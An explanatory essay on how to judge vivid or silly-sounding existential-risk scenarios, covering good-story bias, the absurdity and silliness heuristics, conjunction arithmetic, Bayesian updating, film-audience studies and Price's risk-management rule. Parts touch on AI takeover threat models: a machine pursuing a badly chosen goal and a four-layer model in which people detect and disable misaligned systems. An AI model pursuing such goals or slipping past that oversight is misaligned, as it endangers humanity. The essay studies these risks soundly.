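# How to Judge Vivid and Unconventional Existential Risk Scenarios

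## Existential risks, credences and two opposite errors

An existential risk is, roughly, a threat to the survival of humanity or to most of what humanity might go on to achieve. Researchers study these risks largely through scenarios, which describe particular ways a catastrophe could unfold, such as the release of an engineered virus, the impact of a large asteroid, or a powerful computer system pursuing the wrong goal. People may overestimate the probability of a dramatic scenario because it is easy to picture, and underestimate the probability of a strange one because it reminds them of a bad film. The same scenario can lead to both errors, sometimes in the same person.

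The philosopher Nick Bostrom began the discussion with *Existential Risks* (2002), in which he named the category and suggested in passing that a "good-story bias" leads people to overrate futures that resemble the stories they know. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence (AI) and human reasoning, worried more about the opposite mistake. His 2007 blog essays, including *Availability*, discuss an "absurdity heuristic", the habit of judging a claim improbable because it clashes with what is typical. His book chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) reviews the psychological research. Anders Sandberg's term "silliness heuristic", for dismissing a message because of its surface features, comes from *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic* (2012), a post on the Uehiro Centre's ethics blog at Oxford.

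Sandberg was reacting to news stories about a planned Cambridge project on threats to human survival. The stories carried pictures of red-eyed robot heads, and one headline announced a "Terminator centre". Bostrom thought a war like the one in the Terminator films, between people and armed robots roughly as capable as they are, was extremely unlikely. He took much more seriously the risk that someone would give a badly chosen goal to a machine far more intelligent than people, and placed it fourth in a rough ranking of ways for humanity to end suddenly. Readers who take the films as a guide will overrate the risk of a robot war, but those who laugh at the films may also dismiss the risk from a badly chosen goal.

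### What makes a risk existential

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. Some harms are endurable, such as a stolen car for one person, a recession for a country, or the thinning of the ozone layer for the whole world. Others are terminal, such as a fatal crash for one person or genocide for a people. Existential risks are both global and terminal.

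In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) explains why existential catastrophe should not be defined as extinction alone. That definition excludes cases that worry researchers at least as much, such as a nuclear war after which a small population lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilisation, or a totalitarian government that uses new technology to control the whole world permanently. The definition is also too broad, because physics guarantees that humanity will end eventually, whereas people fear a premature end.

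The exact definition of "existential catastrophe" is still disputed. If it means any event that actually causes the loss of most of the future's value, then helping a stranger across the road would qualify if it led, through an untraceable chain of consequences, to a permanent dictatorship a century later. Greaves finds this result a little strange, though possibly right, and leans towards definitions that use expected value, meaning value weighted by probability.

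### Judging what nobody has observed

Insurers can estimate the probability of a car crash by counting past crashes, but there are no past human extinctions to count. Bostrom mentions asteroids as one partial exception, because small impacts help scientists estimate how often large ones happen. He put collisions with bodies a kilometre or more across at about one every half a million years, or roughly 1 in 5,000 per century. The chance of extinction should be lower still, because he thought that killing everyone would probably take a body 3 to 10 kilometres across. Most serious existential risks have no comparable smaller events from which to estimate their frequency.

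Humanity's long survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Even if most Earth-like planets lost all their life before anything intelligent evolved, any observers would still find a long record of survival behind them, because observers can evolve only where life has survived. Bostrom considered the theory too undeveloped to say how far this undermines the reassuring record on natural hazards. Technologies that do not exist yet have no record at all.

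So people estimate these risks by argument. *What are the odds?* (2025) examines a recent attempt by Cappelen and colleagues, which compares four layers of protection against AI to slices of Swiss cheese. Scientific barriers might keep AI systems from becoming extremely powerful. Humanity might ban the research. The systems might have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable those that don't. Disaster happens only if all four layers fail, so its probability is the product of each layer's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each chance is 50%, the product is about 6%. At 90% each it is about 66%, and at 10% each it is 1 in 10,000. These inputs depend on someone's reading of the arguments, and a modest change at every layer produces a very different result.

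Each of those inputs is a credence: the probability a person assigns to a claim, given what they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* connects credences with betting. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.8 should accept $80 as a price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. The same idea gives one reason why credences ought to obey the rules of probability. A person who assigns 0.75 to a claim and 0.30 to its denial would pay $105 in all for two tickets of which exactly one pays $100, and so would lose $5 whatever happened. (Bets are no use for measuring credences in human extinction, since, as Bostrom pointed out, nobody could collect.)

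It can be reasonable to give some credence to a scenario that later turns out to be impossible. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because people have to make decisions based on what they know.

### Heuristics and biases

When people have few arguments to go on, they rely more on intuition, which uses heuristics, quick rules of judgment that save effort and are often right. A bias is a systematic error, often caused by using a heuristic where it does not work. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked whether a word from an English text is more likely to start with R or to have R as its third letter. Most people chose the first letter, because words like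 "rope" come to mind more easily than words like "park", but R is more common as the third letter. They were using what psychologists call the availability heuristic, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

Availability can lead people to overestimate some risks and underestimate others. In *Availability*, Yudkowsky reports that people judged accidents to cause about as many deaths as disease, when disease causes about sixteen times as many. Accidents are dramatic, and newspapers cover them. People cannot recall events that have never happened, and they tend to treat such events as impossible. Residents of flood plains have turned down heavily subsidised insurance, and one explanation is that they could not conceive of floods worse than those they had lived through. Nobody remembers a human extinction, and Yudkowsky thought people might underestimate the risk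 for that reason, but many people have seen the world end in films, which could lead them to overestimate it.

None of this gives a probability for any particular scenario. Yudkowsky ends his survey by warning against fighting arguments by diagnosing the people who make them, since every uncomfortable truth will seem to fit some psychological error. A critic may be right that a novel about an asteroid strike is apocalyptic and naive, but estimating the yearly probability of a strike still requires astronomy.

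### Odds and updating

Odds are another way to write a probability. They compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so 20% is 1 to 4, 50% is 1 to 1, and 90% is 9 to 1. Odds make it easy to work out how far a piece of evidence should move a credence.

A shop sells second-hand bicycles, and its records show that 20% have a worn chain. A customer picks one at random, so her credence that its chain is worn should be 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. She rides it and hears a rattle. Of the bicycles with worn chains, 80% rattle; of those with good chains, 20% rattle for some other reason. The rattle is therefore four times as likely if the chain is worn, so she multiplies her odds by four. This gives odds of 4 to 4, or a credence of 50%.

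Counting gives the same answer. Out of 100 bicycles, 16 have a worn chain and rattle, 16 have a good chain and rattle, and 68 are quiet. Hearing the rattle rules out the 68, and half of the remaining 32 have worn chains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this process, called Bayesian updating, as setting the probability of every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero and scaling up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. The remaining probabilities keep the same ratios to one another.

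Now suppose the bicycle is also red, and that red is equally common among bicycles with worn chains and those with good ones. She multiplies her odds by one, so the colour changes nothing. Much of the quarrel over vivid and silly-sounding scenarios is about whether "it sounds like a film" is evidence, like the rattle, or irrelevant, like the colour. If false warnings sound like films more often than true ones do, the resemblance is evidence against a warning, and the right discount depends on how much more often. If both sound like films equally often, the resemblance should not change the odds.

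The customer also had a starting figure from the shop's records, which judges of extinction scenarios usually lack. Philosophers call a credence held before the new evidence a prior, and they disagree about what makes one reasonable. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, which for most of them means at least that it obeys the rules of probability. Objective Bayesians also want it to be unbiased, which to them roughly means spreading credence evenly over a certain set of possibilities unless there is a reason not to. Two people who start with different priors can therefore update correctly on the same evidence about a new technology and still have very different credences.

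Putting a flat dismissal into odds also shows how strong a claim it is. Yudkowsky describes a 1977 experiment in which people chose the more frequent of two causes of death and then gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time, which would justify odds of only 9 to 1. These questions were about ordinary deaths and had known answers, so it would be surprising if people's confidence about extinction were better founded. Extreme odds can still be justified when they are calculated from hard data or a well-confirmed model, as with a lottery ticket that has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning.

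### Probability, investigation and action

How probable a scenario is, whether it deserves investigation and whether it deserves action that takes substantial resources are separate questions, but people often treat an answer to one as an answer to all. Yudkowsky recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" to Leo Szilard's proposal that a fission chain reaction could make nuclear weapons possible. Fermi thought the possibility too remote to be worth investigating, but that judgment should also have depended on what was at stake and how much work it would take to find out.

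Sandberg's Uehiro Centre post uses two examples to show when a risk claim is worth checking. If a big asteroid might hit the Earth in the next century and experts gave very different estimates of the probability, most people would happily pay astronomers to settle the matter, even if the risk was probably low, because everyone could then either start preparing or worry about something else. Hardly anyone would pay for a study of the global risk from summoning demons. Sandberg's rule is that the effort spent on checking a claim should grow with the prior probability that it is true, its importance if true, and the future effort that checking could save. Extinction is so important that a claim about it may be worth checking even if its prior probability is low. Yudkowsky similarly argues that the value of information doubles when the stakes double. But higher stakes do not make the claim itself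 more likely to be true.

It is hard to say how unlikely a risk must be before we can stop checking it. Replying to a reader, Sandberg mentioned a threshold of 1 in 7 billion per year, below which even a risk of killing everyone would mean less than one expected death a year at the population of the time. He was not satisfied with this threshold. Counting future generations makes it much lower, and the chance of a mistake in the analysis is easily far greater than probabilities that small. He reckoned that showing a risk to be that small would take three or four independent arguments, even if each were 99.9% certain.

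Drastic or expensive action requires a much higher probability than investigation does. Bostrom considered it misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%, but added that the subject would merit very serious attention even at about 1%. In the same paper, he defends a pre-emptive attack on a country that refuses to control a dangerous technology, in an imagined case where failing to act would very probably lead to catastrophe. He also lists inexpensive measures, such as mapping the asteroids that pass near the Earth. A credence of one in a thousand might justify surveying the sky but not starting a war. A person can consistently call a scenario very unlikely, want a few researchers to examine it, and oppose spending anything further until they have reported.

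## The case for discounting good stories

When people judge an extinction scenario without statistics, they tend to ask whether it sounds realistic. Bostrom argues that a good-story bias distorts this judgment. He supposes that fiction shapes which futures seem plausible, because people encounter the future largely in films, television and novels. Writers and studios choose futures that will hold an audience, so dramatic futures become familiar and seem more likely than they are, while unfamiliar ones that would make a bad film seem far-fetched.

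Bostrom argued that a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without being replaced by another civilisation, would be bad because there would be almost nothing to watch. Films in which human heroes beat off monsters or robot soldiers are common, but he thought sudden extinction might be much more probable. He concluded that people who suspect they are biased toward good stories should lower their credence in dramatic scenarios and raise it in boring ones.

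Bostrom expected the correction to move probability towards the existential risks that are hardest to sell as stories, and possibly to raise the probability of existential risks as a group. Someone who only discounts whatever alarming story is in the news could therefore be wrongly reassured. Bostrom's own example suggests one way the total could rise. If the heroes beat the robots, humanity survives, so the film does not show an existential catastrophe. Moving credence from that ending to sudden extinction adds to the total risk. Bostrom thought fiction generally leaned towards happy endings, with exceptions such as the film *Dr. Strangelove* and Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*.

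The argument applies to intuitions, and has much less force where a credence rests on something else. Asteroid strikes make popular films, but that is no reason to halve astronomers' estimate of how often they happen. Dullness doesn't make a scenario probable, either. Physicists have speculated that a particle accelerator might set off a bubble of altered space, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. This makes a poor story because nobody would see the bubble coming, but Bostrom noted that the scenario seems impossible on the best current theories. His correction offsets a tendency people may have to underrate dull scenarios, but gives no independent reason to believe them.

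### A worked correction

Suppose someone feels that a dramatic scenario has an 8% chance of ending humanity this century and that a dull one has a 2% chance. She suspects that years of watching films have doubled the odds she gives to the dramatic scenario and halved the odds she gives to the dull one. (The factor of two is an assumption; Bostrom gave no figure.)

Her odds on the dramatic scenario are 8 to 92. Halving them gives 4 to 92, or a probability of about 4.2%. Her odds on the dull scenario are 2 to 98, and doubling them gives 4 to 98, or about 3.9%. The dramatic scenario had seemed four times as likely as the dull one, but now the two are about equally likely. Humanity can end only once, so she can add the two probabilities, and her total falls from 10% to about 8%.

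Now suppose she can think of five dull scenarios and gives each 2%. Her total starts at 18%. After the same correction, the dull scenarios together account for nearly 20% and the dramatic one for about 4%, so the total rises to about 24%.

When odds are small, halving or doubling them roughly halves or doubles the probability. The dramatic scenario's probability therefore falls by about half, and the probability of each dull one roughly doubles. The total rises if the dull scenarios together started with more than half the probability of the dramatic one. If the dramatic scenario starts at about 8% and two dull ones start at 2% each, the total stays at about 12%.

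The case for discounting good stories therefore depends heavily on how many dull ways there are for humanity to end. People probably undercount them, since a scenario that nobody tells stories about is also hard to think of. Bostrom tried to allow for this by including a catch-all entry, "something unforeseen", in his rough ranking of sudden extinction risks. He placed it above natural disease and asteroid impact.

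### The cost of detail

Yudkowsky's second argument for discounting good stories is that they need detail, and detail lowers probability. This applies regardless of what anyone has watched. By the conjunction rule of probability theory, A and B together can never be more probable than A alone, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens. The probability of both is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A.

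One of his examples is a forecast of war fought with nanotechnology, meaning machines built at the scale of molecules. In the forecast, China refuses an international control agreement and an arms race follows. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of any nanotechnological war is 10%. If there is a 30% chance that such a war would begin with a Chinese refusal, the probability of the more specific story is 3%. If an arms race would then come before the fighting in half of those cases, the probability of the full story is 1.5%. Yet the full story is more compelling than "there might be a war", and experiments have found that people often rate the more detailed description as more probable, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

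In his 2007 essay *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky advises readers to examine each detail of such a story separately and ask how anyone could know it. If the story involves China, for example, they should ask why it has to be China. He once tried this on an acquaintance who admired a theory that universes reproduce through black holes because they evolved to make advanced civilisations manufacture them. Yudkowsky pointed out that universes are more likely to reproduce for any reason at all than for that specific reason. His acquaintance had heard support for the claim that universes reproduce and had taken it as support for the whole theory.

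Yudkowsky thinks people mistakenly average the plausibility of a story's parts, so that a believable detail makes up for an unbelievable one. He would have them add up the implausibility instead, measured in bits, where each bit halves the probability. A claim with an even chance of being true adds one bit, and a claim with a 1 in 16 chance adds four. If the claims are independent, together they add five bits, which is a probability of 1 in 32, so including the more plausible claim makes the story half as likely as the less plausible claim alone. The Alignment Forum's *Burdensome Details* explains that a forecaster can sum over any details about which she makes no claim, so a forecast of "a war" covers wars that begin in any country.

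He had made the mistake himself. In his 2008 chapter he recalls giving a 90% chance that someone would develop artificial intelligence between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 as the most likely year. Looking back, he could not say where he had got the numbers.

A detailed story can reasonably raise a reader's estimate of a danger by drawing attention to a cause she had overlooked. Someone who has never considered how a town could lose its drinking water may hear a story about a chemical tanker overturning beside the reservoir, and may then rightly think a loss of water more likely than she did before. But the tanker story cannot be more likely than a loss of water from any cause, so her credence in the general danger should be at least as high as her credence in the story.

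### "And" and "or"

A forecaster describes a catastrophe that requires seven things to happen in turn. Each has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, so each seems safe to assume. But the probability of all seven is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48%, which makes the scenario slightly less likely than not.

Next take seven independent hazards, each with a 10% chance of happening. Each sounds unlikely. The chance of avoiding all of them is again 0.9 multiplied by itself seven times, or 48%, so the chance that at least one happens is 52%. Tversky and Kahneman found that people guess too high when everything on a list has to happen, and too low when any one item would be enough. (The 52% depends on the hazards being independent. If they could only happen together, the chance of at least one would be 10%, and if no two could ever happen together it would be 70%.)

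Extinction could come from an engineered virus, a nuclear war, a machine with a badly chosen goal, or something nobody has thought of, so the claim that it will happen is a disjunction. Any particular story about how it happens is a conjunction, since every step must be true. Finding a weak step in a story about a virus is a good reason to lower one's credence in that story, and perhaps some reason to lower it in engineered pandemics, but very little reason to lower it in extinction from any cause. Yudkowsky remarks that a list of alternatives makes for an awkward prophecy, which may be why forecasters seldom offer one.

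The same arithmetic applies to arguments that there is nothing to worry about. Yudkowsky imagines someone who dismisses the risk of nanotechnological war by claiming that a United Nations commission will develop the technology first, that it will stop the technology from spreading until a defence exists, that the defence will work against every accident and attack, and that it will keep working indefinitely. The plan is specific and sounds well thought out. If each of its four parts has a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is about 66%, which leaves about a one in three chance that the promised protection fails.

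A list of safeguards is much more reassuring if any one of them would be enough. If five independent safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000. In the Swiss-cheese model of AI risk, any one of the four layers would likewise be enough. A reader judging a detailed reassurance therefore needs to know whether the plan depends on all of its parts or only one.

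A scenario may deserve more credence because it is dull, but its length can still count against it, as one of Bostrom's scenarios shows. In it, humanity's successors gradually evolve into something worthless. Minds that can quickly copy themselves compete for resources, and those that spend time on play or anything else people value lose to those that don't. Only a single authority at the highest level could prevent this. Bostrom sets out the scenario in eleven steps and calls it a suggestive narrative rather than a proof. Some of the steps are background remarks, so it would be unfair to treat them as eleven independent claims. But if they were, and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance of all eleven being true would be about 31%.

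Yudkowsky worried that a preference for specific stories also leads people to spend money on the wrong protection. They might pay more for diplomacy to prevent a nanotechnological war with China than for a defence against nanotechnological attack from anywhere, although the defence would cover more cases. He cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complained both before and after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 that the US government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot" terrorism and taking money from emergency services that could respond to any disaster.

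### Fiction as evidence

Bostrom starts from a credence that fiction has distorted and tries to correct it. In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky argues that correcting it is not enough, because a story is the wrong place to start. He writes that when he brought up advanced AI, the first reply was about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time.

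People would ask whether building a very smart machine hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. Yudkowsky did not think they believed the films, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the story. But they treated the film as a historical case that might or might not repeat itself. In his 2008 chapter he explains this as a mixture of availability and anchoring, which is the tendency to start from whatever figure is at hand and adjust too little. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated anchoring with a wheel of fortune. People who saw it stop at 65 gave a median estimate of 45% for the share of African countries in the United Nations, and people who saw it stop at 15 gave 25%, although they knew the wheel had nothing to do with the question. Yudkowsky suspected that a two-hour film could have a stronger effect than the wheel.

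Another of Yudkowsky's reasons for not starting from a story is that a story contains only one possibility, while a forecaster should spread credence over many, including ones she can't describe. A novelist has to give her hero a sword or a crowbar, and can't write that he has the sword with 30% probability and the crowbar with 20%. Someone who opens a discussion of AI by asking whether machines will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has picked one highly specific future out of an enormous number.

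To show how much that skips, Yudkowsky compares the capsule future to a claim that needs 100 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds. The claim starts at odds of about 1 to 10<sup>30</sup>, and 98 doublings bring it to 1 to 4, or 20%. Four more would bring it to 80%. Nearly all of the evidence is needed just to make the possibility worth discussing, and someone who got it from a film has none of that evidence. The figure is only illustrative, but the point holds for smaller numbers. Yudkowsky thought even rebutting the film was a mistake for the same reason. A debate that begins with *The Matrix* turns into one about armies and who would win, and leaves out how many different kinds of artificial mind there could be.

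Some of what a novelist writes can still be informative. In an argument about brain implants, someone cited a Vernor Vinge character who had them and didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about the medical history of a fictional person. He allowed that Vinge's choice might reflect what Vinge expected, and that if it did, it deserved the weight of one author's opinion.

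Yudkowsky points out in a footnote that good stories do not have to be fiction. *Good-Story Bias*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, says that people shape their predictions to sound good as stories, even though being a good story doesn't make an outcome more likely. If so, an expert's sober report could have the same fault as a film, and its readers would have less warning.

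### How much to discount

The argument shows which way to adjust each scenario's probability but gives very little help with the total, which is very sensitive to the size of the correction. Nobody has measured how large that correction should be. With one dramatic scenario at 8% and five dull ones at 2% each, a factor of two raised the total from 18% to 24%. A factor of one and a half would raise it to about 20%, and a factor of five to about 48%.

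The bias was a hypothesis when Bostrom proposed it. He introduced it with the word "suppose" and appealed to films his readers could remember. He also admitted that the data on how people judge risk were ambiguous. Some of the data suggested optimism. About three quarters of motorists thought they drove more safely than the typical driver, and almost half of the sociologists in one survey expected to become one of the top ten in their field. But many researchers believed that the public overestimated well-publicised dangers such as plane crashes and murders, and a 1999 poll found that people overestimated a large range of ordinary health risks to themselves. A 2001 study found the available data consistent with the public estimating risks rationally, apart from a slight bias. All these findings concerned personal risks, and Bostrom thought it hard to infer much from them about existential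 ones. Six years later Yudkowsky wrote that there was still no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk.

A person may also have corrected for this bias already. Bostrom wondered in a note whether the more favourable recent studies reflected a public that had learned from the earlier ones. If so, the biases researchers measure may change as people learn about them. Someone might first feel that a robot war had a 15% chance, then remember that she had seen too many films and halve her estimate to about 8%. If she then reads Bostrom and halves it again, she ends at about 4% and has counted the same bias twice. She can't easily check whether she has corrected enough, because people in anchoring experiments usually deny that the anchor affected them. Telling them to ignore it makes little difference, which suggests that people more often correct too little than too much,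 at least when the anchor is a number on a wheel.

The hardest evidence to square with the discount comes from a study of *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film released in May 2004 in which global warming shuts down an Atlantic current and brings on an ice age almost at once. *Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004) compared the answers of 1,118 German cinemagoers just before and just after they saw the film. The researchers expected it to make climate change seem more probable. Instead, the share of viewers who called climate change "very probable" fell from 41.8% to 25.7%. Most of the movement was to "rather probable", and the share of doubters rose only from about 9% to 11%. The researchers suggested, in an explanation they called highly speculative, that viewers had expected slow warming, saw an instant ice age, and transferred their doubts about the film to climate change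 itself.

*Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) reports a similar finding among 301 cinemagoers in Norwich. Their concern about climate change rose slightly, from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale, but their estimate of how likely they were to experience it in their lifetime fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale. One viewer said a month later that the film made the subject seem "a million miles away".

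National surveys in the United States found the opposite. Leiserowitz's article *The Day After Tomorrow*, named after the film, reports that people who had seen the film were more likely than others to believe that warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or cause a new ice age. This is what Bostrom would predict. Viewers were also more convinced that climate change was real and more worried about it. Leiserowitz controlled for demographics and politics, but people who choose to see a climate film may differ in other ways from those who don't. The German and British researchers avoided that problem by questioning the same people twice, though neither study had a control group who hadn't seen the film.

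The American and German results therefore conflict even on climate change in general. Self-selection may explain part of the conflict. If people who already believed in climate change were more likely to see the film, American viewers would look more convinced than non-viewers whatever the film did. In Germany, 91% of viewers already called climate change very or rather probable before the film, so their answers had more room to fall than to rise. In Britain, Lowe and colleagues concluded that the film had reduced belief in extreme events, the opposite of what good-story bias predicts. None of the film's viewers were judging human extinction. But if a film can make a real danger feel like fantasy, then films have already made some people's credence in dramatic scenarios too low, and Bostrom's discount would lower it further.

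## The case that calling a risk silly is a bias

In November 2012 journalists presented the University of Cambridge's plan for a project on existential risk as a story about killer robots. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) reported that the project would, "believe it or not", study a robot takeover "Terminator style". Fox News' *Terminator center to open at Cambridge University* did list the four threats the founders wanted to examine: artificial intelligence, climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology. The last three have little to do with robots. Waibel (2012), in *Robot uprising risk to be studied*, repeated the BBC's report that scientists thought it "dangerous" to dismiss such concerns, and illustrated it with a robot from the Terminator films.

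In a Uehiro Centre post, Sandberg traces the coverage to ordinary habits of journalism, which can produce such stories even if nobody dislikes the project. A staid old university studying wild futures makes a good contrast, and a silly story can still attract readers. An editor wants a picture that everyone will recognise, so she picks the Terminator, even if the researchers have explained that they are worried about something quite different. Other outlets copy the story and distort it a little more, and the next journalist learns about the subject from those versions.

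Sandberg thought such coverage encouraged people to use the silliness heuristic, and distinguished four kinds of silliness. A message is epistemically silly if it looks false because it offends common sense or seems to have no credible experts behind it. It is practically silly if it looks useless because nothing would change for the listener if it were true. It is socially silly if it comes from low-status people or has the wrong branding, so that anyone who considers it risks looking foolish. It is politically silly if it threatens the listener's community, because discussing it seems harmful or because it violates a sacred value.

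An official who hears that a professor is worried about intelligent machines could have all these reactions at once. She might think that machines can't think, that she can do nothing about it in this year's budget, that her colleagues would laugh, and that her party has promised to support the technology industry. Only the first bears directly on whether the danger is real. But she dismisses the message in the same way whichever reaction prompted her, and she may not notice which one did. Sandberg doubted that people reason carefully even about epistemic silliness, since they rarely try to estimate a prior probability and tend to mention the lack of expert support in order to end the discussion.

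Silliness also spreads by association. Sandberg compares it to disgust, because people extend it to anything that touches or resembles a silly thing. A paper about badly chosen goals in computer systems seems silly because a film has the same subject, and a colleague's work on pandemics may seem a little silly because she belongs to the same institute.

Sandberg accepts that the heuristic filters out a lot of nonsense, but objects that it suits only messages about things people have experience of. Bostrom had made a similar point about intuitions in general, that people learned to manage dangerous animals, poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics by trial and error, but nobody can learn about extinction that way. Sandberg concludes that people who reject risks from future technology out of hand are overconfident. This does not show that silly-sounding risks are likely. If the feeling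 that a risk is silly carries no information about unprecedented technologies, people should ignore it and judge the risk on the other evidence.

He also considered how researchers could avoid triggering the heuristic. They could give their work a name so bland that newspapers would ignore it, but then the public and funders might not care about the results either. He preferred to lead people slowly from one sensible proposition to the next until they accepted a conclusion they would once have called silly. Someone could use the same method to argue for a false conclusion, though, because a long chain of steps can be improbable as a whole even when each step sounds reasonable.

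### The absurdity heuristic

Yudkowsky's essay *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007) is about the narrower habit of judging a claim improbable because it clashes with what is typical. An egg unscrambling itself and water flowing uphill both seem absurd. The habit usually gives the right answer, since most objects do not fall upwards. Yudkowsky describes three circumstances in which it becomes a bias.

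People may know the underlying laws and still go by appearances. A rising helium balloon looks like an exception to the rule that things fall, but anyone who can calculate the forces on it should trust the calculation. More generally, people may have abstract information that ought to override the impression of absurdity. Yudkowsky's example is someone who refuses to accept studies finding that extra spending on medicine has no net effect on health, because everybody knows that medicine cures people. Whether or not the studies are right, rejecting them only because the result sounds absurd is a bias. Lastly, the typical features of the world may change over the period in question. In 1913 Lee de Forest was accused of fraud for selling shares in a radio company, partly because he had said that people would be able to send the human voice across the Atlantic before many years had passed.

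Most existential risk scenarios involve such changing conditions, because they concern technologies that would make the future unlike the past. Yudkowsky went further and claimed that forecasters who called things absurd were wrong so often that they would have done better to say "I don't know".

A reader of the essay replied that "absurd" can mean two things. It can mean that a claim looks implausible on the surface, which might be a reason to lower its probability somewhat. It can also mean that the claim has almost no chance of being true, perhaps less than 1 in 1,000, and a bad first impression can't justify a probability that low for a prediction about the distant future. This distinction seems right, and it makes the charge of bias easier to defend, because someone can count strangeness slightly against a scenario without making the mistake that worried Yudkowsky.

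Another reader asked Sandberg whether the silliness heuristic was just the absurdity heuristic under a new name. He answered that the absurdity heuristic covers only highly atypical claims, mainly the epistemic cases, whereas people also dismiss messages for practical, social and political reasons. For example, a minister might treat a warning about a new pesticide as silly because it comes from a group she looks down on, even if the warning isn't absurd. Sandberg acknowledged that he might have described several related heuristics that make people behave the same way.

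### Big bang, low bar

People who laugh at a scenario may be right that it is very unlikely but still wrong to ignore it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2024) defends the risk management rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Huw Price is a philosopher who helped lead the 2012 Cambridge project, so he has an interest in people taking such work seriously, but the rule is standard in aviation and medicine.

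Price does not write it as a formula, but a simple version is to investigate a risk when

p × r × L > c

Here p is the probability of the disaster, r is the fraction of that probability that the investigation and any resulting action would remove, L is the loss if the disaster happens, and c is the cost of the whole effort.

If a new technology has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, a research programme that reduces the risk by 1% on average would save an expected 800 lives (1/100,000 × 1/100 × 8 billion). Suppose the programme costs a government $10 million. If the government values each life at only $100,000, far less than rich countries usually spend to prevent a death, the programme is worth $80 million, or eight times its cost. It would break even if the probability of disaster were 1 in 800,000. If the technology could kill at most 8 million people, the break-even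 probability would be 1 in 800.

Price's main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Cold weather had affected the elastic seals, called O-rings, in its booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied them, had warned of the danger six months earlier, and the day before the launch they argued for hours that it was too cold to go ahead. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, but overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected, one of whom asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that NASA's own engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches.

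The example supports Price's rule, since waiting for warmer weather would have been a much smaller loss than a shuttle and its crew. It is weaker evidence that calling a risk silly is a bias, because the officials were annoyed by an inconvenient message and nobody thought a faulty seal was absurd. The engineers were also clearly experts, having designed the part they were worried about, and Price acknowledges that expertise is much less clear-cut in the case of AI.

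He wrote the paper in response to *Nature*'s 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The journal's editors thought that talk of an all-powerful AI encouraged countries to race to build it, which helped technology firms attract investment and resist regulation. They also thought such talk let a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. They called warnings about existential risk "fearmongering narratives" and contrasted them with serious discussion of actual risks.

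Price replied that leading AI researchers such as Stuart Russell were among those giving the warnings, and that the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the warnings with the certainty such high stakes require. He thought the two sides should not face the same burden of proof. Following the philosopher Heather Douglas, he compared an emergency room with a criminal court. Doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Wrongly dismissing an existential risk could mean losing everything, so Price put the heavier burden on those who want to dismiss it.

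That is persuasive when the precaution is cheap, such as paying for research. When the precaution is drastic, such as halting work that might cure diseases, a false alarm could also lead to many deaths, and the two burdens become more equal. Price's argument also partly misses the editors' point. Their two reasons concern the effects of talking about doomsday, and someone could believe there is a substantial risk of extinction and still think that public talk about it does more harm than good. But the word "fearmongering" suggests that the editors thought the danger was exaggerated, and they gave little argument for that.

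Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether dramatic warnings about AI distract people from its present harms. They ran three online experiments, which involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities. Participants who had read the warnings remained highly concerned about present harms. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically draw attention away from present problems. The results are evidence against a simple distraction effect on the public, but the experiments did not test whether doomsday talk helps technology firms or speeds up an arms race.

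Price suggests the risk of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from AI. It isn't obvious what a single flight should correspond to, but the choice may hardly matter because AI researchers' estimates are so much higher. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers in a 2023 survey answered a question about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their mean answer was 16.2% and their median was 5%, which is half a million times Price's limit.

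### How far to trust a tiny number

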